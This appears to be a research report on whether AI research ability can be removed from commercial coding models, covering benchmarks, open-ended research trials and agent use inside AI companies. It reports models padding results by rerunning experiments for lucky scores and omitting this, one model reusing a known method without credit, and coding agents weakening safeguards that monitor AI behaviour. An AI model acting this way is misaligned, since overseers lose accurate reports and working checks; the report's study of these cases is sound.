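In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) came close to correlating coding and research scores by forecasting both with one method. They used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, then used that rating to predict its benchmark scores. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and used METR's RE-Bench scores for eight. For January 2026, they forecast that the best agents would resolve 87% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and that agents would score 0.73 on RE-Bench.

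Pimpale and colleagues' method assumes that one general score can predict both benchmarks, so it cannot show that both depend on the same skill. The method would work equally well if the benchmarks measured two separate abilities that both improved with every generation of models. Their RE-Bench forecast was also very uncertain. They expected agents to reach a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

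A researcher could calculate a rough correlation from published scores, but it would be hard to interpret. In METR's runs, 21 of the 36 models listed passed fewer than a tenth of their attempts at RE-Bench tasks, and ten of those passed none, so RE-Bench cannot rank those ten against each other. The strongest models do differ on RE-Bench, but their SWE-bench Verified scores are no longer reliable.

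GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model that OpenAI specialised for coding, passed 25% of its RE-Bench attempts, compared with 38% for GPT-5. This may be a sign that coding and research skill can diverge, but with so few tasks and attempts, the gap could be due to chance.

A better study would run recent models on both kinds of task with the same scaffold, and use RE-Bench's original scores instead of pass rates. It would need coding tasks that the models had not seen, such as those in DeepSWE, and models released within a few months of each other, so that release date mattered less. It would also need many models. With 20, a partial correlation of 0.47 would have a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.76. With eight, the interval would run from −0.43 to 0.90, which includes both moderate negative and strong positive correlations.

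### Factor analyses with more than one dimension

Factor analysis resembles principal component analysis but counts only the variation that benchmarks share. Researchers who have applied it to language models disagree about how many factors there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) identifies several skills across 60 models and 44 benchmarks (eight, according to Zhu). Some of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors.

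Zhu used scores from July 2026 for 96 model configurations, each tested on the same twelve benchmarks. (A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high reasoning effort.) The rule Zhu had chosen in advance kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, after adjusting for release date, the benchmarks divided into agentic work, academic knowledge and hard physics reasoning. The table gives the loadings of five of them, which measure how strongly each benchmark goes with each factor:

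| Benchmark | What it tests | Agentic work | Academic knowledge | Physics reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval | Paid professional work | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics problems | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

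SciCode is a coding test, but its scores correlate more strongly with scores on science questions than with scores on Terminal-Bench. Programming for research may therefore draw on something that ordinary agentic work does not. But SciCode covers natural science, not AI research, and its problems require knowledge of subjects such as physics or chemistry. RE-Bench requires an agent to run experiments and respond to the results, so its scores might well correlate more strongly with Terminal-Bench than with science questions.

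The three-factor result is also tentative. The factors correlate strongly, with two pairs at about 0.7, and the estimates are imprecise. For example, GDPval's loading on agentic work could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.99. Adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval for that drop included zero.

Zhu also tested whether several factors predict a model's score on a left-out benchmark better than its average score on the other benchmarks does. For the four benchmarks of economically useful work, the average, which reflects a model's general level, explained 77% of the variation in scores. Three factors, which also reflect its particular strengths, explained 81% with the best-fitting statistical methods, but the average predicted better with other methods.

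Krakauer removed the first component from the five benchmarks and found that the tests formed two groups, competition maths with graduate-level science and school arithmetic with HumanEval. Correlations between the groups were mostly negative, for example −0.68 between HumanEval and the science test. This is partly because, when five tests have nearly equal weights in a component, each model's remaining scores must roughly cancel out once that component is removed. The average correlation will then be close to −0.25 whatever the tests measure, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The grouping is more informative than the negative signs, though with 19 models it could easily change.

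Individual benchmarks also combine several abilities. Sha and Zhao estimated that 134 agents' task-by-task results on SWE-bench Verified varied along at most about eight independent dimensions. Correcting for the pass-or-fail scoring reduced this estimate to about four. Removing AI research skill from a model might therefore badly damage one part of its commercial coding ability with little change in the total score, so a developer should also check the results for each task.

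*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) divides planning into two abilities: reasoning about what an action does and whether a plan is valid, and working out which situations can be reached and which steps any plan must include. Larger models and longer reasoning do not improve both equally. The tests are formal puzzles, which are very different from planning an experiment, but the results suggest that an ability as general as research judgement could also have parts that improve at different rates.

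### Differences between models and separation within one

All these analyses explain why some models score higher than others. The ADeLe Team, whose own method rates how much of each ability a task demands, points out that factor analysis cannot detect an ability that nearly every model has or lacks, because it would not explain differences between them. For example, every recent model can write a working loop in Python, so that skill would not appear as a factor even though both coding and AI research depend on it. If all current models were equally bad at choosing research questions, research judgement would not appear either.

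A low correlation between coding and research scores would not prove that a developer could remove one ability without harming the other. Both might still depend on basic skills that every model has, and removing those skills would damage both.

A high correlation between coding and research scores would not prove that removing one ability from a model must damage the other. The two may rise together from one model to the next because developers work on both, and still be separable within a single model. Testing this requires removing one ability from a model's weights and measuring the effect on the other.

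## Trials of open-ended AI research

Agents have a score to improve in RE-Bench and a bug to fix in SWE-bench. Much AI research starts with no such defined goal and depends more on research judgement, which is hard to grade automatically. Most tests of judgement therefore rely on human experts or compare an agent's result with one that researchers have already reached.

In 2026, several groups gave open-ended AI research tasks to agents that were already good at engineering. If a model codes well but does research badly, then research requires something that coding does not, which a developer might hope to remove or avoid teaching.

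### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers the agents could not look up. Each was a central question from a different paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but was not yet public. An agent spent six days on each question and wrote a paper on it, which the original authors graded as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

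One question was about how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables. Distribution shift occurs when new data stops resembling the data a model learned from. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had a virtual computer, web access, $3,000 in API credits for the model, and further credits for GPUs. The researchers intervened three times: to repair a fault in OpenClaw, to extend the five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

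The agents did all the research engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one of them worked out that four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The original authors were impressed with the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. They still rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on distribution shift 1 out of 6.

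In the distribution-shift run, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could work, and wrote a paper on that negative result. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called its conclusion "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts do not show that every attempt would fail. Each of ten rounds of AI review ended with a recommendation of weak rejection, but the agent kept revising the paper and never looked for a new approach.

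Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures in the agents' logs. The table adds an invented example of how each could affect a software customer.

| Failure | What the agents did | A similar problem in commercial software |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is good enough to publish | Drew conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial data | Submitting a patch that passes the tests but that no maintainer would accept |
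| Uncreative responses to flaws in the design | Added caveats and narrowed the claims | Adding special cases to a design that needs replacing |
| Ineffective backtracking | Made small changes but never restarted the project | Continuing to build on an unsuitable database |
| Poor awareness of resources | Finished with more than half the API budget unspent | Stopping an overnight job after an hour |
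| Instruction drift | Exceeded the page limit and ignored rules about exploration time | Forgetting the customer's coding conventions halfway through |

Only the first failure has much to do with research specifically, and the only specialised skill it involves is knowing what a conference expects. A developer that deliberately made a model more prone to the other four would also be selling a worse coding agent.

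Even so, commercial software seems to demand less of these abilities. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar agent running an older model, Opus 4.6, built and released an iPhone app on its own. The contrast with Opus 4.8's failure at research is some of the most direct evidence that research takes more than coding skill. But the comparison covers only one app and two papers, and an app, unlike an original paper, can follow a familiar pattern.

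The AI reviewers told the agents about many of the problems that the human experts later raised, such as the use of hand-picked examples, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents gave the serious problems and the minor complaints similar weight. A model may therefore be able to recognise a weakness in research before it can decide what to do about it. The evidence for this is thin because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

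Kirgis and colleagues repeated the distribution-shift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether the scaffold had caused the first agent's problems. The new agent found a real dataset to work with, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. Its experiments were still too small and contributed nothing new. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way from the first agent, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

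The study consists of only five runs on two questions, and two of the runs were pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The fault in OpenClaw reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report failure, which may have pushed one of them towards its negative result.

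Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team have publicly said that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon, which could have biased the study's design and their reading of the logs. They recruited coauthors with different views and released reviews and logs for others to check. The coauthors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgement or became locked into their first conclusions. A developer choosing a forget set would have the same difficulty settling on a diagnosis, and each one would call for different data.

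### When a model already has the idea

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test that casts doubt on the simplest explanation for these failures, which is that agents can do everything except come up with good new ideas. The test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, requires an agent to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers have published. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

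On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it slowed training considerably. Compared after similar training times, it achieved 15% of the gain. For example, if the existing method had scored 50 and SDPO 60, Sol's technique would have scored 53.5 on the generous assessment and 51.5 after adjusting for training time. The improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

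Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. This result may understate what the model could do, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues give this limit as their reason for not testing Fable 5.

Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. If the scores of such runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true score, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out of its own.

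The agents in the shadow evaluations, by contrast, gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, possibly because they had no score to beat and so gained less from a lucky run. In either case, a person has to decide whether to believe the agent's conclusions, which takes research judgement and reduces the time that automation saves.

Epoch AI also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging where the method came from. It had searched the code it was given for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate trial, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result.

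Giving the models the idea did not close the gap, because they also had trouble making a known method work. Telling a bad method from a badly run experiment takes both debugging and research judgement, so the two skills are harder to separate than they look in a list of tasks.

In InnovationEval, pasting a paper into the prompt was sometimes not enough, which also weakens the objection that users could make up for removed machine learning literature this way. But models that had learned about SDPO in training fell short too. They lacked some practical skill that was never in their weights, so a developer could not have removed it. InnovationEval has so far covered only one human technique, and another might be easier to reproduce.

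### Inventing a method and tuning one

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests invention on a larger scale, with 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent may change one component of a system, such as the optimiser or the measure of error. The rules prevent it from gaining points by enlarging the model or training for longer, and its change must work in at least three settings. The agent can read the code for at least three strong human methods, so it must improve on them.

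On each measure, the weakest human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human methods average 42.6 rather than 50 because different methods win on different measures. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 34.9. Opus did beat the human methods in optimisation and theory (50.1 to 41.3) and in robotics (45.6 to 41.7). On language models, the area closest to AI R&D automation, Gemini was level with the human methods (43.8 to 43.7), while Opus scored 35.0. Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined methods they had been shown and rarely invented new ones.

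Lyu and colleagues then tried giving the agents more knowledge through web search, detailed explanations from the papers behind the human methods, and textbook material. The gains were modest, and the agents could get as much from a few more rounds of trial and error. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the agents have enough knowledge but are bad at turning it into testable hypotheses. If so, removing the literature from a model's weights would reduce its knowledge, which is not what currently limits its research.

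Giving the agents more freedom did not help much either. In five tasks on pretraining language models, they could divide their computing budget among small and large trial runs as they liked. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the budget. The agents seemed to have little skill at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, and that ability is one of the more promising targets for removal.

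These models dated from spring 2026 and were limited to 20 actions and three test runs per task. Slightly earlier agents were much weaker. In *MLRC-Bench*, which is based on seven machine learning research competitions, the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between a basic solution and the top human entries. Newer models still have difficulty when they aren't given a measure of success. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that five models fell below the target on 25 research challenges in which agents had 12 hours to develop their own experiments and measures of success.

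### Testing judgement without the coding

All these tests require an agent to write code as well as make decisions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests the decisions alone by asking a model to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the 95% interval around the model's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so its result was barely distinguishable from guessing, which would score 50%.

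Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, reran the test in November. Two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, although these models are far better at coding than their predecessors. This is consistent with the ability to judge research proposals not improving along with coding. But TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would have worked better.

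METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to do a more practical task, designing new AI evaluations. Its staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A test with measured outcomes supports the opposite conclusion. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and measures the last two. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate agent running Opus 4.8 carries it out on one H100 GPU, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. The model never writes experiment code itself. Human experts used the same coding agent and had the same limit of 40 GPU-hours. The eight tasks cover subjects such as fine-tuning and choosing pretraining data.

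Jaffe and Sherburn express taste as a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2, which is equivalent to doubling the speed of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best expert attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). So at least one part of research judgement had reached expert level by October 2026, despite the poor results on TASTE.

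Opus 4.8 failed both shadow evaluations but had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best experts. The difference is probably due to the scores TasteVal provides. A model can ask for one after every experiment and usually gets it within ten minutes. The same model can therefore be nearly as good as an expert at choosing experiments that raise a known score, but bad at deciding whether its results answer the research question.

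Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the score on four of the tasks, telling the models only that a hidden measure existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had access to the score, so the lower figures understate how well the models perform relative to them.

As in InnovationEval, the models were also weak at accounting for random variation between runs. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The best human researchers first measured how much identical runs varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

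### Judgement as a removal target

Some models are bad at choosing problems and recognising an adequate answer. Even if a developer could remove their judgement about open-ended questions, it would achieve little, because they have little of it. These models contribute to research mostly through engineering and experiments with a clear score. Their users would hardly notice the change, since people already make the decisions that require this judgement.

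Removing research skill from a model would matter more if research judgement improved, but that judgement might then be inseparable from the judgement customers want. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has closely followed general ability. Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that taste may have improved through general progress, without developers training for it directly. If so, a developer could leave every research exercise out of training and still produce a model that designs good experiments.

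Epoch AI's tests of office work show how much customers would gain from better judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that included both graphic design and planning research projects, and the best models scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that those two newer models also failed to meet the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model that learned to recognise an inadequate research plan would probably also get better at recognising an inadequate design or software specification. Customers would pay for that, so developers have a good reason to train for it.

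Some judgement may be specific to machine learning, such as a sense of how large an improvement must be to survive at a larger scale. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains separate models, called critics, to assess ideas for machine learning agents. A developer could keep such judgement in a critic for its own researchers and sell a coding model without one, so it would not need to remove anything from the coding model's weights. But a rival that bought the coding model could train its own critic and connect the two.

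Better AI reviewers could also make the separation short-lived. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer that reliably judged research would provide a reward for reinforcement learning. Developers could then train research judgement into the main model much as they now train coding.

### Progress without research judgement

These results may matter less if AI development can progress far through tasks with a clear score. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that faster progress may not depend on open-ended research. Agents are best at tasks with measurable results, such as making training cheaper, speeding up kernels and raising benchmark scores.

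There is some evidence that progress in AI development does not depend on agents having good research judgement. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, given a brief prompt, found training settings, chose GPUs and ran the script that post-trained a smaller model, Luna (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*). Neither task required a new research question. METR's finding that AI was probably speeding up development at Anthropic is also easier to explain if progress does not depend on such judgement.

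TasteVal gives a further reason to doubt that invention is essential. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. They found none among the human experts' submissions either. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined existing techniques, and 20% followed a known recipe. Forty GPU-hours is little time to invent anything, but much of the work inside AI companies may also consist of combining and adjusting what already exists.

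Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, accept that agents can speed up narrow work such as improving efficiency, but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress. They appeal to Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If agents make a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

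If agents make half of the work 100 times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If they do the same for 90% of it, research goes about 9 times as fast. The disagreement is therefore largely about what share of AI research has a clear score, which none of these trials measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

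Even a twofold speedup would be large by the standards of the companies' safety frameworks, and it would come from skill at engineering and running well-measured experiments. Removing research judgement from a model would leave those skills intact, so any organisation with competent researchers could supply the judgement itself and use the model for the rest.

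## Coding agents at work on AI development

People at OpenAI and Anthropic still choose most of the research questions, while coding agents do a growing share of the other work. Both companies have published figures on how the work is divided. The agents are largely the same ones the companies sell to programmers, so the figures also show how much of AI development a commercial coding product can do.

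### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's September account, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The company counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

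OpenAI also added up how long the agents ran, counting eight hours as one agent-workday. Until June, the total was lower than the hours people worked. By mid-August, it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This measures activity, so an hour an agent spends on a failed approach counts as much as an hour in which it fixes a bug.

Over the same period, researchers at OpenAI contributed code faster and ran more experiments. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in August since the company began tracking them in January 2025. The increase coincided with growing use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

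In January, agents at OpenAI mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. That use kept growing, but by August researchers were also using agents much more for technical help and for monitoring runs. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments had fewer visitors, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined. The skill that removed this bottleneck in AI research is also commercially useful, because every large software company needs people to fix colleagues' broken tools.

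People at OpenAI set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. They also step in while agents are working. Over a six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

### Good at monitoring, weak at inference code

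*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a second set of figures, which OpenAI published on November 18. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they had learned to keep the tasks agents fail at, the success rate would have risen without any improvement in the agents.

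Use of coding agents was also growing quickly. The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October at list prices, about four times the August figure, though a switch to more expensive models may account for some of the rise. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson finds a similar pace in Epoch AI's analysis of the spending.

Success varied greatly with the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) treats the other 75% as failures in its summary. But the 25% counts only successes without human help, so the rest may include tasks that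 an agent finished after someone stepped in.

In OpenAI's figures, coding agents seem to do some kinds of engineering well and others badly. They are good at monitoring training runs, which takes some knowledge of machine learning, and bad at writing serving code, which is part of running a product and which some customers also write. If AI research and commercial coding required separate skills, an agent sold to programmers should instead do best at the work most like its customers' and worst at the work specific to AI.

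Monitoring may be easier. An agent that watches a run has to read graphs and logs and report anything unusual, while one that writes inference code has to change a complicated system without slowing it down or corrupting the model's answers. The agents may also lack specialised knowledge, since they can learn little from public code about how OpenAI serves its unpublished models. That would support the idea that making large systems perform well takes different knowledge from ordinary coding. A developer who wanted to remove that knowledge would also have less to remove, because the agents don't yet seem to have much of it.

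The interviews in the November report suggest that agents have started to contribute ideas as well. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that staff credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but said that Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. "Helped generate" could mean that the agent proposed an idea, or only that it ran the experiments in which a person noticed something. Staff still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", but one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

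OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. The question was hypothetical, but computing power limits how many experiments a team can run, so the respondents evidently thought the agents did much more than save typing.

### Anthropic's account of its own work

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

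Two cases in the June essay *When AI builds itself* show Claude applying the same skill to AI research and to a commercial product. In the first, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would normally expect this to take two or three days. In the second, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, through which customers' programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

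Both jobs required patient debugging in a large, unfamiliar system, and a developer could hardly remove that skill for only one of them.

Anthropic also had a Claude model judge whether Claude Code sessions had succeeded. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Open-ended tasks are those without a clear specification, such as fixing the crashing jobs. People can confirm that fix by seeing that the crashes have stopped, but they had no similar way to confirm answers to the research questions on which agents failed in the shadow evaluations.

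The essay includes one test of how well models choose what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' Claude Code sessions when the researcher took a detour, for example while working out why a training run kept crashing. It showed models the session up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer better in 51% of cases and the later Mythos Preview's answer better in 64%.

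In these cases, the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models had become better at avoiding certain mistakes but were still far from matching good human decisions. Many of those decisions were about debugging, so making them well would help any programmer.

### More code and more progress

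Anthropic says its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa analyzes what the figure implies for research, starting with the possibility that work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If agents speed up only the coding, and all the code is useful, Amdahl's law limits the gain. Engineers who spent half their time on other work could at most double their output, and to produce eight times as much, they must have spent no more than an eighth of their time on it. Few engineers work like that, so at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong. The agents may have sped up the other work too, or engineers may be producing a lot of code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing. Anthropic gives examples of such code, including exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and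 conclusion.

Human review of the extra code became a bottleneck at Anthropic, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. AI companies have an additional reason to be careful, because their agents can edit the software that monitors them. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI systems.

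### Inside tools and outside products

OpenAI's staff use the same Codex product that the company sells to customers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares its use by individual customers, outside organisations and OpenAI's own staff. Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses it. The median OpenAI researcher produced more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the median employee in a legal role produced 13 times as many.

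Outside customers are moving in the same direction, though less evenly. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Each week, more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once. In October, more than two thirds of OpenAI researchers ran at least four agents at once at their busiest point on an average day, according to The Rundown AI.

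However, insiders sometimes have a better model. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its release, and much of the evidence in the June essay concerns that model. Insiders may also have newer tools. OpenAI says its September figures miss some use because its researchers' tools change so quickly. Anthropic now limits what outside users of Fable 5 can do in frontier model development, so its product and its internal tools no longer have quite the same abilities.

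Another difference is what the agent can access. Claude could fix the crashing training jobs because an engineer had connected it to Anthropic's cluster. A customer with the same model would have no such cluster, and no private code or records of past experiments for the agent to read. An agent's value for frontier development therefore depends on its access to these resources as well as on its weights.

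Neither company describes a separate research model that its staff use instead of the coding agent. The overlap is partly intentional. The Information reports that OpenAI focused on coding partly because it could help automate researchers' work, such as running experiments. Removing everything that helps with research from such a model would defeat part of the company's purpose in building it.

### Who does the measuring

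The Next Web points out that every number in the Codex paper comes from the company that sells Codex. Anthropic's figures have the same weakness, and some rely on one Claude model's assessment of another. Both companies have reasons to present their agents as useful, though a company worried about regulation might prefer to report a slower pace of research.

Surveys of staff are particularly weak evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and objected to its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also noted that people are poorly calibrated when they answer such questions.

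An outside evaluator can correct some of this. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, but readers could not tell from the public wording that the figure was so close to 2.

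METR based its November estimate of a doubled pace on the models' benchmark scores, which are a better guide to progress than counts of code or agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the pace had increased by a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But METR's estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, so it cannot show which of the agents' contributions mattered, or whether better debugging helped more than faster experiments.

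### A coding agent that rewrites itself

Some experiments isolate the link between coding and AI development by letting an agent improve an AI system with little or no human help. A well-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a Python scaffold, and tries to produce better versions of the scaffold.

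In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It examines records of benchmark tasks that the agent failed and proposes an improvement, which the agent then implements by editing its own code. The system tests the new version on coding benchmarks, either SWE-bench or Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. It uses the scores in choosing which versions to keep and which to modify next. Because the archive holds more than the current best version, a very good agent can descend from a mediocre one.

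After 80 rounds, the agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. The useful changes included better tools for viewing and editing parts of a file, and a step that generates several patches and chooses among them. These are ordinary software improvements that did not require the agent to know how to train a neural network, so removing knowledge of the machine learning literature from its model would probably have made little difference. The process would have stopped if the model could not fix bugs, but then the agent would also have been useless to a programmer.

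The Darwin Gödel Machine is much weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, because its language model's weights never changed. Kirgis and colleagues note that parts of the search process also stayed fixed. A better scaffold helps a model use the abilities it already has, but the gains are likely to run out as the scaffold's obvious faults are fixed. Companies have since raised SWE-bench scores far above 50%, largely by training better models. An agent would have to improve that training for self-improvement to continue from one generation of models to the next.

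### Automated search over training code

Several projects have applied the same method of trial and selection to the code that trains a small model. In Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch (2026), an agent repeatedly changes the training code for a small language model, runs it and checks a fixed measure of error or efficiency. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a much larger search over ways of training NanoGPT, another small model, and reported that its agents beat the human baseline. The table compares these projects with similar ones.

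| Project | What the agent changes | What decides whether a change is good |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | Scores on SWE-bench and Polyglot |
| AIDE2 | The tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop | Scores on separate benchmarks |
| Autoresearch | Training code for a small model | Training error or efficiency |
| Prime Intellect's search | Training configurations for a small model | Training speed and the quality of the model |
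| Anthropic's speed test | Training code for a small model | Running time, with checks that the code is still correct |

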